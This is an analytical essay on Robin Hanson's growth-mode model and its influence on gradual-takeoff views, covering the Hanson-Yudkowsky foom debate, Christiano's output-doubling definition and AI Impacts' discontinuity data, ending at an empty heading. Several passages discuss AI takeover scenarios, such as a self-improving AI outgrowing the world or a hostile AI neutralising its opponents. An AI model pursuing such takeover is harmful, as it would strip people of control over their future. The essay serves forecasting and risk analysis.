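# Robin Hanson's influence on gradual-takeoff views and economic forecasts of AI

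## Hanson's two claims: growth comes in modes, and AI will transform the whole economy

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University. Before turning to economics, he researched AI, from 1984 to 1993 according to the magazine Reason. Two of his claims recur in later forecasts of AI. The first is that the world economy has passed through a few long periods of steady growth, which he calls growth modes, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. The second is that machines able to do most human work would start another, much faster mode, and that the change would happen across the whole economy instead of coming suddenly from a single project.

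Both claims bear on what AI researchers call takeoff, the period in which AI's effect on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. People disagree about how fast takeoff would be and where it would start. In a local takeoff, or "foom", one AI project improves itself and outgrows the rest of the world. In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI systems change the world greatly before the most powerful ones arrive. Economists can measure the speed of takeoff by how long world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, takes to double at its current growth rate. This doubling time was roughly 15 years in the late twentieth century, which means growth of a little under 5 percent a year.

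### Three modes in two million years

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) tried to fit all of human economic history with a few exponential curves. He revised the paper several times, and the numbers below come from the May 2000 version.

Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so historians infer it from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and extra production led to more people rather than richer ones, so population is a rough measure of production. The economic historian Brad DeLong had used this fact to build a series of world output reaching back to one million BC. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures in that series, which came from a single 1960 source, with two newer ones of about ten thousand people around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. His revised series had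 54 data points over two million years. Only two of them fall before 10,000 BC, so nearly everything the model implies about hunting societies depends on those two population guesses.

Hanson first tried adding exponential curves together, each with its own starting size and doubling time. A slow-growing curve that starts large dominates the sum until a faster one that starts tiny overtakes it. Four curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for a hyperbolic curve, in which growth speeds up continuously. But one of the four, which had a doubling time of 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, matched no recognisable kind of economy. It seemed to be needed only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry.

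He then replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's contribution, y is the new mode's, and the power a controls how sharply the economy shifts from one to the other. With a = 1, the formula is the plain sum again. As a becomes very large, C approaches the larger of x and y, so the economy switches at once. As a falls toward 0, the transition lengthens without limit. Hanson reads a power above 1 as a sign that the two modes substitute for each other, as hunting and farming did when they competed for land and labour. A power below 1 suggests that they complement each other, as farming and industry did, since better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial technology. To handle three modes, he nests the formula, combining hunting with farming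 and then the result with industry.

The CES version has as many free parameters as the sum of four curves and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 percent.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | |
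| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | 0.094 |

Animal brain size is not an economy. Hanson added it, from the fossil record, as the growth process that mattered before humans spread.

The entries for industry give a doubling time of 6.3 years and date the start of its dominance to 2020, though the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years. The programmer Hal Finney questioned both figures on a mailing list in March 2000, asking whether agriculture could really still outweigh industry. Hanson replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, where growth runs at only half its eventual rate. The algebra supports him, because under the CES form overall growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When x equals y, the weight is one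 half, and half of industry's rate means a doubling in about 12.6 years. With a power as small as 0.094, the weight takes some 430 years to rise from a tenth to nine tenths, from roughly 1800 to the 2230s.

That fixes the arithmetic, but, as Hanson pointed out, it requires counting much of the non-farm economy of 2000 as part of the "old" mode. He suggested, "though only weakly", that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750.

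Hanson released a substantially revised version in October 2000. Its abstract keeps the three modes and both ways of fitting them, and a mailing-list post of September 2001 gives the doubling times as 224,000, 904 and 6.3 years, so the fit seems hardly to have changed. Hanson's wording, however, became more cautious. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The later text, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, says it "could see" one, and the new abstract says the evidence only "weakly" suggests it.

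### From past jumps to an economy that doubles in weeks

To forecast with the model, Hanson assumes that the next speed-up in growth will come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by the past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The shortest comes from a jump like the one from hunting to farming. In one illustration, he supposes that the change first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040, provided that it hit no limits.

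He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." The precision is mostly an artifact of the method. The estimate rests on three past jumps, one of which starts from the size of animal brains. Of the two jumps between economies, the one to industry was less than half complete, according to the model, when Hanson wrote. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of formula. His sum of four exponentials, fitted to the same data, gives a next doubling time of 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson (1998) first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* with a range of one month to four years. By 2004, a summary quoted by Econlib, an economics website, had narrowed the range to between seven and sixteen days, although no new transition had taken place.

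The date of the jump is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the CES model puts the next mode in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson wrote. Using the number of doublings from brain growth instead moves the date to 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting how much output would grow by 2000. The sum of four exponentials gave a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. The CES model, which he prefers, gave only 22, because it put industry's dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. He concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates. That seems fair, but the test was easier than forecasting a new mode, because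 the industrial transition was well under way by 1900 and the models only had to continue it. A test on farming data from before 1700 would have been closer to forecasting a mode that has not yet left any trace in the data.

Hanson later found some support in archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that the model needs growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. New finds pointed to a gradual change, among them stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected. It is too early to draw a conclusion from this evidence, because a gradual change also fits the view that growth has accelerated continuously, without any modes.

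Perhaps the most sensible verdict on the extrapolation appears on Cold Takes, the blog of the AI forecaster Holden Karnofsky: there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and Hanson's numbers are a best guess about what happens if they do.

### Why the next mode would need AI

The growth-mode model leaves open what would cause another jump. Hanson gave his answer to a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

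Hanson first argues that most inventions have little effect on growth. A tractor or a building has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular gain in one part improves the whole only a little. Most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things, not from research labs. These small gains average out more in larger systems, so the world economy, the largest system, should improve most smoothly. Its output from 1950 to 2003 supports this, since no single technology had a visible effect on it.

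An innovation confined to one sector therefore cannot start a new mode. Hanson argues that even radical nanotechnology would only make the capital used in manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing made up less than a tenth of the American economy. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so anything that could replace human workers, or greatly improve them, would affect every sector at once. Manufacturers could also produce capable machines far faster than parents and schools can raise new workers, a point he developed in a formal model of growth with machine intelligence.

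Hanson guessed that the most likely way to get such machines within a century was to copy human brains in software, making what he later called ems. General AI systems have instead come from machine learning, so his guess now looks wrong. But his economic argument requires only machines that can do most important mental tasks, whatever their design.

The article puts the next doubling time at "somewhere from a week to a month", after a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. That range does not quite follow from the 15-year doubling time Hanson gives there, which would yield about three weeks to three months. It fits much better with the six-year doubling time of the CES model, which the article leaves out. The article's tone also seems a little stronger than Hanson intended. He complained on Overcoming Bias that the published opening, in which he expects a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution,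 was bolder than his last draft, which said only that one "may" come.

In Hanson's picture, change spreads gradually through many firms and industries, but the whole transition may be very short. If the next transition is as gradual as the industrial revolution was, relative to the speeds involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and within two more years it might grow a millionfold.

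### The debate with Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, Hanson debated where takeoff would start with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected a local takeoff, on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both used at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

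Yudkowsky's case starts from feedback, in which an AI able to do AI research designs a better AI, which can then design a better one again. In *Hard Takeoff*, his post of 2 December, he noted that it makes no difference whether the program rewrites itself or builds a successor. He thought that such a loop would either fizzle out or run away. For the rest of the world to keep pace, each improvement would have to make the next one easier by just the right amount, and he saw no reason to expect that. He declined to predict a curve because progress would include sudden insights, jumps and bottlenecks that no equation could capture. As a precedent, he cited the evolution of the human brain, which left every other species far behind.

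Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to fund UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and then led a team that did so. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without having become radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that no single team can supply them.

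He then listed conditions that determine how far a winner pulls ahead of its competitors. A lead shrinks when information leaks and rivals copy the best design, when everyone works to shared standards, or when firms buy inputs from each other, since the winner's gains then also enrich its suppliers. A lead grows when a design depends on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later ones easier. Hanson saw a historical trend toward smaller leads. The form of life now covering the Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but farming and industry left much more room for latecomers, mainly, he thought, because information had become leakier.

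Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own design. He thought this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools improved, but the people using them kept the same brains. Hanson answered that he could not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

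Much of the disagreement is about which past events resemble AI. If AI resembles farming and industry, information leaks and rivals catch up, but if it resembles the arrival of human intelligence, rivals may not catch up. Engelbart's story is a single case, and it is stronger evidence against a small team of people pulling ahead than against a machine that can redesign itself doing so. The human brain is also a single case, and chimpanzees had no way to copy it or buy its products.

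A narrower disagreement, about how uneven software progress is, can at least be tested with data. In *How Different AGI Software*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that a small team could capture a large share of world income if AI software came in unusually big lumps. He saw no sign that it did, and asked those who disagreed to assemble a dataset of software projects that showed otherwise. He added that he had never put the chance of a local takeoff at zero.

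Some of Hanson's 2008 claims have aged badly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hanson's praise for Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He agreed with its founder, Douglas Lenat, that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Systems that learn from enormous amounts of text have since surpassed Cyc. They did so with a great deal of broad knowledge, though, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea that progress depends on a single brilliant design.

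Later accounts also tend to make the transition Hanson predicted sound slower than it was. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson's side of the debate is that people gradually invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries. That is a fair description of his view of innovation, but in his growth model the switch to a new mode takes about five years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later defined slow takeoff using doubling times, so his definition is easier to compare with the numbers in Hanson's model than with the debate.

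### Influence, citation and agreement

Many people now hold views that resemble Hanson's, but the resemblance is poor evidence that their views came from him. The best evidence is an author naming Hanson as a source of the idea. David Roodman does so in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of long-run growth for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writing that he "was influenced by writings of Michael Kremer in 1993 and Robin Hanson in 2000." A citation is weaker evidence, because it proves that an author knew of Hanson's work but the argument might not depend on it.

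Sometimes a later writer's views resemble Hanson's because both drew on the same earlier work. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve that reached infinity in 2026, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained such acceleration with a model in which a larger population produces more ideas. Hanson cites both. A later writer who expects explosive growth may have taken the idea from Kremer and not Hanson, or may have drawn on both, as Roodman did. If an author reaches Hanson's conclusion without acknowledging or citing him, and the two share no source, one can claim only that they agree.

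## Gradual takeoff: what Paul Christiano kept and what he rejected

People often treat Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor in the debate about takeoff. Astral Codex Ten describes a "gradualist torch" passing from Hanson to Christiano. This reputation rests mostly on Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), which argues for a gradual takeoff. Hanson had reached much the same conclusion ten years earlier, but Christiano's argument is shorter and doesn't use most of Hanson's reasons.

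### The argument of *Takeoff speeds*

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a worse version is usually easier to make. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. He concludes that the world will already be changing very fast by the time incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

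Christiano also describes the fast-takeoff view as a jump in the growth of world output from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent, without passing through 30 percent. He expects growth to reach 30 percent first, because some earlier system will be good enough to cause that much growth but no more. He thought that AI able to produce 50 percent growth would probably come years, not months, before AI able to produce 100 percent.

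The first premise is nearly trivial, because a worse version might precede a better one by only an hour. The argument works only if the worse version comes years earlier and is very useful, which Christiano defends mainly on economic grounds. Developers want their systems to be useful, so they will make any change that adds a lot of value as soon as they can. Investors have the same incentive. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the world, and earning enormous profits for those six months. He thought the history of technology fitted this pattern well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

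To make the forecast testable, Christiano defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every growing economy would meet the definition, because if output doubles in one year, it also at least doubles over any four-year interval containing that year. Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19 percent a year, and Christiano put world growth in 2021 at 3 to 4 percent.

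The word "slow" is misleading, and Christiano stressed that slow takeoff means more change, sooner. If weak systems are already useful, they will have transformed the economy by the time superintelligence arrives; otherwise, the world will look fairly normal until shortly before. He once compared slow takeoff to an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, and warned that people would have only a few years to respond. Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Counting from today, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later than Yudkowsky does. His objection seems right, but it doesn't affect Christiano's forecast. Christiano is not certain of that forecast, and puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

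### What comes from Hanson

Christiano discussed Hanson in the comments on the LessWrong version of the essay. One reader doubted that other people meant what Christiano did by slow takeoff. Christiano agreed that some of them mean there will never be a singularity, but said this was not the view of Hanson, "who I take as a central example of a slow takeoff proponent." The reader then asked whether Hanson would disagree with anything important in the essay. Christiano replied that Hanson makes many more detailed claims, for example that AI is messy and has lots of parts. He thought many of these claims were wrong, irrelevant to the conclusion, and a distraction from the strongest part of the argument.

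This proves that Christiano knew Hanson's arguments and had sorted through them, but not that he learned the conclusion from Hanson, and he does not say that he did. Astral Codex Ten goes further, describing the essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones, but that is an outside reader's judgment.

Christiano set aside claims that were central for Hanson, including the claim that progress comes from thousands of small insights. Christiano's argument would still hold if a few big insights mattered most, as long as people used each one early, while it still made only a modest difference. He also doesn't need ems, or growth modes, since he prefers to describe past growth as hyperbolic.

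Christiano also gives feedback a larger role than Hanson did. He accepts Yudkowsky's point that AI that improves AI leads to runaway growth, and adds only that AI that is mediocre at this will come before AI that is great at it. In 2021 he imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after six months, and again three months later.

### Would Hanson's forecast count as slow takeoff?

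Hanson's growth model gives definite numbers, so one can check them against Christiano's definition. The calculation below is new and comes from neither man.

Suppose first that the old economy and a new AI sector simply add together. The old economy doubles every 15 years, so it grows 1.2-fold in four years. The new sector doubles every 2.3 weeks, the slowest of the three estimates from Hanson's preferred model, so it grows from 1 percent of the old economy's size to parity in about 15 weeks. World output completes its first one-year doubling at about parity. A year earlier the new sector was millions of times smaller, so world output grew only 1.2-fold in the four years before that, and Hanson's forecast fails the test.

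It fails by a wide margin. A comment under the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates how fast AI output could grow and still pass. If it triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI rose from almost nothing to parity and human output grew a little, so the economy had already doubled once. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the limit, whereas a sector that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows almost seven-million-fold in a year.

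Simple addition makes the switch too abrupt, so Hanson's CES formula is a fairer test. With its power set at 0.094, the value he found for the shift to industry, the new mode starts to raise growth long before parity. Output grows about 1.5-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, or about 1.9-fold if the old economy doubles every 6.3 years, industry's full growth rate in Hanson's model. Both fall short of a doubling. With a power of 2.4, the value for the shift to farming, the switch would be even more abrupt than under simple addition.

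Hanson's later wording leads to a different answer. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 post in which he expects a transition lasting "roughly a decade", after which the economy may double every few months or faster. If the growth rate rose by the same proportion each year for ten years, taking the doubling time from 15 years to three months, output would triple in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The forecast would then pass easily, but it would fail if most of the acceleration came in the last year or two of the decade.

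Hanson and Christiano agree that change will be continuous and spread across the whole economy. They disagree about its speed, at least going by Hanson's model, in which the change is gradual only compared with a takeoff lasting days or hours.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long section-by-section response to the essay, and then argued with Christiano about it in a chat. They disagreed most about whether a slightly worse design has only a slightly smaller effect.

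Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech", he said, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano had already answered this in the essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a simple change could make their descendants far better at both. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they would already have made such a change. Yudkowsky replied that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a small change that opened up a huge range of abilities, so such changes exist and AI developers may come across one.

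That shows that a jump is possible, but not how likely one is when thousands of people are looking for the change. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to put the analogy on a timescale. Chimpanzees and humans are separated by seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, too short for a four-year doubling. Alexander called the comparison very forced, and Christiano persuaded him not to give the analogy much weight.

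Yudkowsky also argued that feedback has thresholds. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average and runs away if it leads to 1.001. In the same way, AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come a month or an hour before AI that is great at it. Christiano answered that machines should overtake human researchers when they become about as fast, not when they are already vastly faster. If the final system could run away in a day, then some system years earlier could have run away in a month, and would have done so first. His reply depends on being able to compare the speed of AI progress before and after machines take over the research. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress at all, and the two never settled this.

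A third objection, from Yudkowsky, was that regulation and slow adoption would keep most of AI's benefits out of the economic figures. He said that designing a vaccine already took a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules ended the world. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. By the end, he said his main update from the conversation was how much of Yudkowsky's view depended on regulation and slow adoption.

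Yudkowsky also charged Christiano with repeating Hanson. He wrote that the essay seemed to come from "the same hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, and that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's hopes for smooth and specialised progress. He added that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position on what he called the "Eliezer-Hanson axis". Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's views had done badly as predictions for 2015 to 2020, and that nobody should claim to have foreseen events without saying beforehand what to expect. Yudkowsky's charge is also partly misdirected, because GPT-3's breadth counts against Hanson's belief in specialised tools, a belief that Christiano's argument does not rely on.

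Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet and came closest on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, but agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of what Christiano forecast. Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended, and they left the bet unfinished.

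Christiano did make smaller predictions. He expected coding assistants to improve step by step from nearly useless to very valuable, which is roughly what happened. He also expected competitors to erode the chipmaker Nvidia's lead, but Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. That failed prediction matters for Hanson's view too, because both men expect rivals to catch up with a leader.

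### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Yudkowsky's claim that events had refuted Hanson prompted others to check. The most careful attempt, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searches the debate for predictions that later events could test and assesses whose followers would have been more surprised.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, the hand-coded store of knowledge, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
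| Which comes first, AI or ems? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Will AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |

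The overall verdict is slightly in Hanson's favour, most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, algorithms became about 44 times more efficient by one measure, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold.

Several readers disputed the scoring. One would have given Yudkowsky the question about sharing, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and averaging two models works only if they started from the same point. Another credited Yudkowsky with being right about short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson with being right about the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

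The second verdict seems fairer, since the table leaves out GPT-3's generality, the point Yudkowsky cares about most. On the evidence up to 2023, Hanson was right about how the AI industry would work and wrong about what kind of system it would build. Christiano's argument depends much more on how the industry works, so the evidence supports it better than it supports Hanson's.

### Hanson on AI risk since then

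Hanson's views on AI risk have changed less than the technology has. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and the money had other uses. In 2023 he told The New Yorker that people worry too much about the singularity, since an AI would not be able "to push a button and destroy the universe," according to George Mason University's *Can we stop runaway AI* (2023).

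Hanson's reasons are mostly the ones he gave in 2008. A local takeoff needs an advance that is unusually large, improves a wide range of abilities, and stays secret within one project for a long time. He considers each of these rare and the combination even rarer. He adds that the owners of a profitable and powerful AI would test and monitor it, and would probably notice if its goals changed. In a later debate he said that humans might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, and that the measure he watches is the share of jobs AI can do more cheaply than people.

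*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson's probability of AI doom below 1 percent, but its readers questioned what that number means. Hanson expects artificial descendants to replace humanity eventually and does not regard this as a disaster, though many people would. Christiano also expects a gradual takeoff but is more worried, because a few years of very rapid change leave plenty of chances to make a fatal mistake.

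### Is output the right measure?

Christiano's definition assumes that AI will visibly affect world output before the decisive moment. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also checked the definition against past output for the research group AI Impacts, disputes this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the decisive moment is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth could easily speed up years after that, because new products take years to spread through the world economy, while a hostile AI would only have to neutralise its opponents.

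Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, though growth in world output did not really pick up until about 1850. He concedes that there are other analogies, and Christiano objected to this one. Christiano also told him that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past technologies, so companies could deploy them widely in the months or years before much better versions exist. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

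Kokotajlo prefers to judge takeoff by whether there are warning signs, whether people know the risks, how many powerful AI systems there are, and how strange the world has become by the critical time. These criteria are closer to what people worry about, but much harder to measure. He has a similar complaint about forecasts of when AI will arrive. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo thinks this is much better than waiting for output to double in a year, because it ignores delays in adoption. But it still defines AI by its effect on growth, so it could miss a system that is dangerous before it is useful.

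The objection weakens Christiano's definition more than his argument. Weak AI systems could greatly change politics, war and research while economic output barely moved, and most people would still call that a gradual takeoff. But if Christiano dropped the definition based on output, he would lose the only version of his forecast that anyone can check against published statistics.

### The forecast in late 2026

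World output is still growing by a few percent a year, so neither of Christiano's two doublings has happened. This is little evidence of whether he or Yudkowsky is right, because Christiano's definition concerns only the order of the doublings, and Yudkowsky also expected ordinary growth until the end.

AI research itself should be more informative, because Christiano predicted that AI would automate it gradually. A steady rise in the share of research tasks that AI can do unaided would fit his account better than a jump from useless prototypes to complete automation, though it would not rule out a threshold later.

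Economists disagree about how much automation would speed up the wider economy. Charles Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of a Journal of Economic Perspectives article, compares the economy to a chain whose strength depends on its weakest link. Tasks that only people can do will hold back growth even as machines get much better at everything else. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. At 5 percent, output would double in 14 years.

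Anton Korinek, an economist who now leads research at Anthropic, expects something faster. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports his warning that fully automating AI research could trigger a growth explosion within three years. Such a rapid change would leave little time for a complete four-year doubling first, so the takeoff could be fast by Christiano's definition even if it happened across the whole economy.

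## The historical record as evidence: AI Impacts and David Roodman

Like Hanson, AI Impacts and David Roodman treat AI as one more case in the history of technology and growth, and ask what usually happened in earlier cases. Forecasters call this taking an outside view, in contrast to reasoning from the inner workings of AI, as Yudkowsky did when he argued from self-improving programs. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, explained in Filan's interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* that if someone claims AI will make a huge jump, one can check whether other technologies make huge jumps, and then ask whether anything about AI would make such a jump more likely. AI Impacts did this for individual technologies, and Roodman did something similar for the world economy.

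### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, an invention that takes it to 800 today represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers counted discontinuities of more than 10 years and called those of 100 years or more "large". They called a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside it.

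AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions and ended up with 37 or 38 trends (its pages differ on the number). Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years of progress, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust discontinuities.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
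| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship Great Eastern, about 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
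| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Counting in years makes a jump look enormous when the earlier trend was nearly flat. The Eiffel Tower counts as a discontinuity of about 10,000 years, because builders had barely exceeded the height of the pyramids in the previous four thousand. (AI Impacts did not class it as robust.)

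About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but the researchers chose cases that looked likely to have one, so this is not an estimate for technology in general. A follow-up on LessWrong, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It guessed that about 4 of the 50 (8 percent) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and said even that may be too high. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

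The pattern of jumps fits Christiano's economic argument fairly well. Product features such as the size of a ship had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for everything else, and were also more prone to jumps than measures of overall performance. We would expect this if jumps happen mostly where few people were trying hard to make progress. The Paris Gun, for example, could fire a shell 25 miles up, but it was built to frighten Parisians, and similar guns may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate, although the image-recognition contest had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

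Transatlantic flight is a harder case for gradualists. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they set no record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so smooth progress in range and speed produced a sudden jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. AI's usefulness could jump in the same way if it depended on passing some threshold, even if AI's test scores rose smoothly.

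### Is AI different?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, might bring a jump in progress when most technologies do not. AI Impacts finds none of these reasons convincing but considers the question open.

One argument is that developers could copy the first such system onto many machines at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces a slightly worse one on each. Copying can therefore enlarge a jump but not create one. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm that someone will suddenly find. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps.

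AI Impacts' reply to the intelligence-explosion argument is less satisfying. It points out that feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world, so we need a special reason to expect this one to. But a technology that does its own research is unusual, and supporters of the argument would say that this is the special reason. AI Impacts says that a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its view.

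The page also starts from an "extremely low base rate" of jumps, citing about five verified cases equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The finished study found 63 events of that size, though most were not robust. Those who predict a jump still bear the burden of proof, but it is lighter than the page implies.

### Did AI Impacts get this from Hanson?

AI Impacts used a method much like Hanson's and reached a similar conclusion. It also collected the kind of evidence he had asked for when he challenged his opponents to assemble data on uneven software progress. But its own pages show only that its staff knew his work and agreed with parts of it.

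Hanson's clearest contact with AI Impacts is an interview in September 2019, more than four years after its discontinuity project began. In its summary, AI Impacts notes that he "famously disagrees" with the idea of AI arriving very quickly and in one place. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, highlights his interest in "lumpiness", meaning how much of AI's progress will come from a few big improvements. She also reports that he thought human-level AI was a century or several centuries away, while AI researchers estimated about 50 years, so agreeing with him about jumps did not mean agreeing about dates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* mentions him only for his complaints about early population figures. None of these sources credits him with the method or the question.

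### Roodman's equation

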